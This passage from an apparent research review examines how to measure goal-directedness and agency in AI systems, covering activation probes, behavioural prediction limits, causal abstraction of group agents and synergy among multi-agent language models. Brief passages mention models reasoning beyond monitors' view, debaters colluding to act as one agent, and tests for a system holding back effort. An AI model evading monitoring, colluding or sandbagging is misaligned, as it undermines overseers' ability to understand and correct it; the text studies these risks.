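Arghal and colleagues also probed the model's internal activity, using probes like those in the Sokoban studies. One probe received this activity and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square was the model's position, the goal, a wall or open floor. The researchers compared activity from just before and just after the model wrote out its reasoning.

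| Probe | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move (25% by chance) | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Before reasoning, the model's activity contained a rough map of the grid. Even on the largest grids, the probe's best guess for the position of the model or the goal was less than two squares off on average, but it often missed walls. After reasoning, the map was harder to read from the activity, while the next move was easier to read. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe predicted the whole sequence better from the activity before reasoning, though it got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

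The rough map recovered by the probe can help distinguish mistaken beliefs from a missing goal. If the model represents the goal as one square further left than it is, a move that is wrong on the real grid may be optimal on the model's map. About 58% of the model's non-optimal moves were optimal on the recovered map, which is consistent with a model that pursues the goal using an inaccurate map.

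But any inaccurate map will match some wrong moves by chance. The recovered map also explained slightly fewer of the model's moves than the true grid, about 83% against 87%. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the maps explained more moves than the true grid, partly because more moves then counted as correct.

Evidence that the model uses the map is weak. In the Sokoban network, changing the plans that the probes had found changed the route. But when Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in a single layer at the points where they had read the map, the model's choice of moves did not change. It changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. The map may be spread over many layers, or the probe may have found information that the model no longer uses at that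 point.

### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

MacDermott and colleagues begin with cases in which behaviour gives no evidence of a goal. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese can behave in the same way as one wandering about. If a black hole pulls the mouse in whichever way it runs, random moves are as good as any for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole. MEG is 0 in the grid without cheese, but the mouse may still want some. They accept this point and describe MEG as a measure of how much evidence certain variables provide. On that reading, a score of 0 means that the mouse's behaviour in that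 grid cannot reveal the goal, and an experimenter should try another grid.

It is harder to identify the goal in detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or something yellow. It may want to eat now or to keep other mice away. Adding or dropping conditions always gives more possible goals.

Experiments can separate any two of these descriptions. Offering a mouse a yellow sponge would test whether it wants cheese or yellow things, just as the useless key tests whether an agent seeks the goal square or keys. Experiments cannot separate all the possible descriptions, so an observer has to decide which differences matter. For example, an observer who wants to protect a cheese shop does not need to know whether the mouse prefers cheddar.

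Other agents complicate the calculation. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may run the wrong way because it has misread the smell or because it wants to mislead the other. To work out one mouse's best move, the observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits the use of formal scores for groups of agents, but an experimenter can still remove one mouse and watch the other.

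Some researchers argue that looking inside the system does not avoid the objection, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese.

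Rajcic and Søgaard's failed experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, which is that one kind of classifier could not identify a task from the raw weights of many different networks. Probes have worked better on the activity of one network while it performs a task, as in Sokoban. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier might explain the result, although a linear and a non-linear classifier both failed.

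A measurement can depend on a framework without being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but two observers who both measure it against the road will get the same number. Likewise, observers who agree on the possible goals and devices will calculate the same probability for the triangle. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative for this reason. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures altogether, but they ask researchers to state their assumptions. They prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations, where researchers can check, for example, whether a behaviour persists when conditions change. This check is close to testing for a system-level goal in the sense of an outcome the system reliably produces.

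### Limits on prediction from behaviour

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may not be able to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for systems that choose the best action according to their own model of the world. The proof assumes that this model is exactly right about the effects of each action in the conditions the observer has seen.

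Their example is a medical AI that wants patients to recover and chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Suppose 40% of patients have good blood pressure. B cures all of them and A cures half. Each treatment also cures a third of the patients with poor blood pressure. Now the hospital gives everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. One might expect the AI to choose B, but two models of the disease fit all the earlier results and disagree about this case:

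| | A cures | B cures |
|---|---|---|
| First model, after the second drug | 20% of patients | 80% |
| Second model, after the second drug | 80% | 40% |

This is possible because the patients whose blood pressure was good without help may differ from the others in ways that also affect the treatments. The observer can't tell which of the two models the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

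The observations still narrow the range. The smallest advantage that the AI could see in B is

P(good pressure and recovery with B) + P(good pressure and no recovery with A) − 1

which is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The same calculation for A gives −0.8, so the AI could believe that B cures anywhere from 40 percentage points fewer to 80 points more patients than A. If 90% of the earlier patients had had good blood pressure, and B had cured all of them and A half, the smallest advantage of B would have been 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35. The observer could then have ruled out A. Predictions are safest when the new conditions were already common in the old ones.

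Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows that something has changed but the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much earlier behaviour they have seen. Uncertainty about the goal widens the range further. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the medical test at least 90% of the time when the test shows a healthy patient. The guaranteed minimum for B then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nothing connects the AI's goal with the one the observer measures, past behaviour gives no guarantee.

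These limits apply to an observer who watches the AI only in the original conditions. Testing the AI on some patients who take the second drug would resolve the uncertainty. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observations from several environments give tighter predictions than observations from one. But some changes are too rare or dangerous to try in advance, and for those an observer needs to know something about how the system works inside.

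### Outside tests and inspection

Behavioural tests work on any system, including animals and language models whose weights are secret, and they measure the outcomes people care about. But they cover only conditions someone has tried. A researcher who could read the medical AI's model of the disease could predict its choice before anyone took the second drug.

Inspection has the opposite weakness. A probe can detect only what a researcher has trained it to detect, and a search for stored preferences would miss a goal that no part of the system represents, such as the Sokoban network's preference for short routes.

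The written reasoning of language models is easier to read than their internal activity, but it is also becoming less complete. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for earlier models.

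Behavioural and internal evidence are most useful together. Testing a system in changed conditions can show which outcome it keeps reaching, and intervening on its internals can show which representations help it get there. In the grid experiments, the behavioural evidence is fairly strong, but the internal evidence is still mostly correlational.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
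|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Whether one of the listed goals explains the actions better than simple reactions do | Whether the system plans, or has a goal that is not on the list |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | How much better than chance a goal predicts the actions | Whether a low score comes from little skill or little interest |
| Effort relative to ability | Whether a system uses the abilities it has shown on smaller tasks | Whether it also held back on the smaller tasks, or what else it pursues |
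| Changed grids and useless keys | Whether actions follow the goal or something that usually goes with it | What the system does under changes that nobody has tried |
| Probes | What information the internal activity contains | Whether the system uses that information |
| Interventions on internal activity | Whether a particular representation affects the actions | Goals that no part of the system represents |

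## Testing whether the goal belongs to the whole or to its parts

Suppose a coding agent reliably produces working programs in tests. The tests treat its generator and evaluator as one unit, so they do not show whether the generator pursues working programs by itself or only the pair does. An experimenter can investigate this by changing the circumstances and comparing how the parts and the whole respond, or by measuring whether the parts together carry information that none of them carries alone.

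### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the consequences of its actions changed. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. If someone replaced his grass with a type that needs less water, he would probably water it less, whereas a sprinkler on a timer would water it as much as before.

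This definition excludes things that are useful by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that the agent-or-device comparison by Orseau and colleagues uses only a system's actual behavior, so it could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

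0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The experimenter then changes the conditions and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should choose left. If the cheese stays on the right but the mouse now slips to the opposite side 75% of the time, it should also choose left, because that has become the best way to land on the right.

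The same method can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the experimenter gives out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse stands, a mouse that only wants cheese has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. If the mouse kept responding, its position would be a goal in itself.

The answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If no variable records the cheese, the test would identify reaching the right-hand square as the mouse's goal. The answer also depends on where the experimenter draws the system's boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat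 most trained reinforcement learners the same way, because a network with frozen weights keeps its policy after such a change, while training that accounted for the change would have produced a different one.

Ryan Carey, commenting on Zac Kenton's 2022 forum post about *Discovering Agents*, noted that the definition works well when the variables divide neatly into events and the mechanisms that govern them. Language-model agents are harder to divide this way. Their weights stay fixed while they work, so their policy doesn't change during that time if it is defined as the model's whole mapping from input to output. But an agent that reads an error message may try something else, and this counts as adapting if the experimenter treats the agent's notes and history as part of what sets its policy.

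### One agent or two

Kenton and colleagues' test identifies two agents in an actor-critic pair, and neither has reward as its goal. The critic adapts when actions lead to different rewards, because its goal is to predict accurately. The actor adapts when the critic's predictions change, but a change in the rewards doesn't affect the actor if the experimenter holds the critic's policy fixed.

Yet the pair as a whole behaves as if it wanted reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser description with a single agent would also be accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved this using causal abstraction, which compares a detailed causal model with a simpler one that should make the same predictions about interventions. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model with a single decision-maker, who chooses rationally for some goal, correctly predicts the effects of intervening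 on the group.

For the actor-critic pair, the simpler model leaves out the critic and has one agent choose the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose action A leads to a good state 20% of the time and action B 70% of the time. The good state brings a reward of 1 with 90% probability, and the bad state with 10%. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes these numbers.

| Change | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B | Choice in both models |
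|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.66 | B |
| The good state pays 10% of the time and the bad state 90% | 0.74 | 0.34 | A |
| A leads to the good state 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.66 | A |

In the detailed model, the critic predicts the expected rewards and the actor compares the predictions. In the simpler model, one agent compares the expected rewards directly. Both models make the same comparison whatever the probabilities are, so they always agree. The goal of maximising reward therefore belongs to the actor and critic together, although neither has it alone.

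The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are always correct. This assumption fails for a pair that has settled on the worse action after an unlucky start and no longer tries the other. If an experimenter raised the reward for the neglected action, the single-agent model would wrongly predict that the pair would switch to it. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models describe the behaviour that learning settles on, not the learning itself.

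### Shared goals and fixed policies

Parts that share a goal do not necessarily form one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, so modeling the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction when they stay at 0.

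The groups of parts in Watson and colleagues' network got stuck for the same reason. The two agents would fit the single-agent model if each assumed the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then choose 1. Kenton and colleagues' procedure cannot detect this difference because it assigns all decisions that serve the same utility to one agent, which they acknowledge is a mistake when two agents share a goal.

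Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out a group agent. They first exclude trivial cases, such as a constant utility function. A non-trivial agent must respond differently to the same information in at least two sets of circumstances. They then prove that parts whose policies never respond to change cannot form a non-trivial agent, provided that the simpler model meets two conditions:

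1. Every change one can make in the simpler model corresponds to a change one could make in the detailed model.
2. The simpler model does not merge different situations that feed into the group's decision.

A cleaning robot shows why the second condition is necessary. It always removes dust and never removes pet hair, but a simple model records only whether the floor is dirty. In a flat where 80% of dirty floors are dusty, the robot cleans 80% of them. After the owner gets a dog, only 30% of dirty floors are dusty, so the robot cleans 30%. In the simple model, the robot's policy seems to have changed, although the robot still follows the same rule.

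Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and in effect became one agent with a different aim. Freezing their weights would not be enough to rule out collusion, because the debaters may still adapt to each other through the text they exchange.

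### Five countries with 1,000 citizens

To measure how closely a group resembles one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much pollution to allow, and each citizen has the utility function

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total pollution of all five countries, and a, b and d are numbers that differ between citizens. The researchers lowered the citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new Nash equilibrium, in which no citizen can gain by voting differently.

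They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make honest reporting their best strategy. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. Under a random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen decides the level.

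A country with three citizens shows the difference. We ignore the other countries and suppose the citizens want pollution levels of 1, 2 and 6 and have the same value of b. A tax then reduces the level the third citizen wants from 6 to 3.

| Voting rule | Level before the tax | Level after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Random dictator | 1, 2 or 6 | 1, 2 or 3 |

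The simpler model replaces the citizens with five countries that have utility functions of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers then tested the model on 500 new sets of changes. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any change. For the random dictator, it predicted the average of those levels over many draws.

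| Voting rule | Reduction in error | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, each country behaves exactly like a single agent. Adding up the citizens' utility functions gives a function of the same form, whose parameters a, b and d are the sums of the citizens' parameters. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights. The small remaining error comes from the estimation.

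Under median voting, the country follows one citizen's preferences, which also have the right form. But a tax can change who the median voter is, which probably explains why the model is slightly less accurate.

Under a random dictator, a country acts like a single agent with one goal in each draw, but that goal isn't stable, because the next draw may bring a dictator with other preferences. The same tax can then have different results, and the model has no information about who will decide. The model did even worse than the average, perhaps because its network learned chance patterns in its training examples.

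These percentages may overstate the evidence for country-level agents. The baseline ignores taxes, so it is easy to beat. A network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might also have beaten it, but the results don't include that comparison. The translation between the models is also so flexible that one can find preferences to explain a country's choice of almost any level of pollution. The model therefore provides evidence that countries act as agents only if it predicts the results of new interventions, as it did here.

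### Information that no part carries alone

Researchers can apply information decomposition to records of behaviour even when they cannot intervene on the group. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose it as a shared test for claims that a system is more than the sum of its parts. The method builds on mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how many bits X carries about Y. One bit is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss.

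Synergy is information about an outcome that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone. For example, the exclusive-or of two random bits, X₁ and X₂, is a third bit, Y, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only X₁ or only X₂ still has a 50% chance of guessing Y, but someone who sees both knows Y for certain. X₁ and X₂ together therefore carry one bit of information about Y, though neither carries any alone.

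In general, the information that two parts carry about Y divides into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

Redundancy is information that either part could supply. Three simple cases show how these amounts differ:

| Case | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both together | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergy |
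| X₁ and X₂ are both copies of Y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundancy |
| X₁ is a copy of Y and X₂ is unrelated | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to X₁ |

Mixed cases need a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree on one. A common choice is the smaller of the amounts of information that the two parts carry individually, but this can give odd results. If Y is the pair of bits (X₁, X₂), each bit carries one bit about Y and the two together carry two. Under this definition, one bit is redundant, although X₁ and X₂ have nothing in common. That leaves no unique information, so the other bit has to count as synergy.

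A simpler test, called the practical criterion, avoids this choice. It asks whether a description V of the whole system predicts its own next value better than the parts do:

score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Xₖ,ₜ is the state of part k at time t, and the sum runs over all the parts. Suppose V records whether two random bits differ, and V stays the same from one moment to the next while the bits keep changing. V's current value predicts its next value perfectly, and neither bit alone gives any information about that next value, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

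Redundancy can hide synergy from this test because the sum counts shared information once for every part. For example, ten agents might each show two coins in every round. The first coin is the same for everyone and never changes. The second coins change at random, except that the number of heads among them stays even or stays odd throughout. If V records the shared coin and whether the number of heads is even, it carries two bits about its future. Each agent's first coin provides the same one of those bits, and its second coin alone provides no information. The score is 2 − 10 = −8, even though the group has one bit of synergy. So while a positive score is evidence of synergy, a negative score does not rule it out.

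### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to a game in which ten GPT-4.1 agents try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. Each agent guesses a number from 0 to 50 without seeing the other guesses or knowing how many agents are playing. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

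If all ten agents follow the same strategy, they can get stuck. With a target of 84, they might all guess 8, for a total of 80, then all guess 9, for a total of 90, and keep alternating. They need to differ, for example with six guessing 8 and four guessing 9.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a personality and a background, such as quantum computing engineering. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

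Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data to rule out patterns that arise without coordination. One control swapped guesses between agents within each round, which kept the group's total but broke any link between an agent and a role. Another reordered the rounds, which disrupted how agents adjusted to each other over time.

Agents with personalities differed more consistently from one another, and the third prompt increased these differences. The guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error better than in the shuffled data only with the third prompt. Even then, three agents' guesses were barely more predictive than those of the best pair among them, so the agents seem to have aligned with a common signal rather than formed complex three-way patterns.

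The evidence for synergy is less clear. After correction for chance, the practical criterion was above zero on average with all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from a small tendency across many groups.

More groups passed a second test, which measures what two agents jointly reveal about their own next guesses: 37% with the first prompt, 44% with the second and 18% with the third. This test has the same weakness as the example with the pair of bits, because two agents that ignored each other and repeated their last moves could appear synergistic. The results therefore depend heavily on the control. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two, synergy remained under one control with the first two prompts but not the third. Under a stricter control, based on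 simulated agents that follow a simple search rule, it remained only with the third.

The success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy within the groups in the first ten rounds predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl concludes that performance improves only when agents have both shared alignment and complementary roles. This is plausible in the guessing game because agents have to follow the same feedback without all making the same guess. But the result is a statistical association, and the evidence that the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy was marginal (p = 0.053).

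Results were mixed for four other models. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B model solved the game at most 14% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash groups solved it 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the prompt. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck in loops reasoning about what the others would do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept switching between answers.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) overstates the result when it cites the experiment as showing that agents organise themselves into goal-directed units, with roles that nobody assigned. Nobody told any particular agent to guess high or low, but the prompt gave all the agents the same goal and told them to complement each other.

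### Synergy without a goal

Riedl and Rosas apply the same ideas to the parts of language models and to people who work with AI. They report that attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text, show the most synergy in a model's middle layers. Removing the synergistic heads harms performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant heads does. They also cite a study in which people with an AI assistant improved on questions that neither the person nor the AI could answer alone.

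According to Riedl and Rosas, parts must differ in function or context to produce synergy, because perfect copies can only supply the same information. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that it is still an open question how much a group of identical language models with different prompts can gain from synergy.

Synergy does not imply a goal, however. Switches at the top and bottom of a staircase often control the same lamp, which is on when the switches are in different positions. This is an exclusive-or, so the switches carry one bit of synergy about the lamp. But if someone flips a switch and the light goes out, the circuit does nothing to turn it back on.

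A system can also have a goal without this kind of synergy. In the idealised actor-critic pair, the critic's predictions determine which action the actor will choose, so the two parts together give no more information about that choice than the critic alone. The pair still pursues reward, although neither part does so on its own.

Like causal abstraction, information decomposition depends on the researcher's choices. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to measure redundancy. In a language model, for example, a part could be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

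The guessing game shows why the two methods can give different answers. A single rational decision-maker in control of all ten guesses could choose any total from 0 to 500, and would find the target in at most nine rounds by repeatedly halving the range. So a group that gets stuck alternating between 80 and 90 does not fit the single-agent model, even if its guesses contain synergy.

An experimenter could test a more successful group by replacing one agent with a program that always guesses 0. If the other nine raised their guesses until the total was right again, the group would have a system-level goal. But each agent's prompt also states this goal, so the group's recovery would not show that the goal belongs only to the whole.
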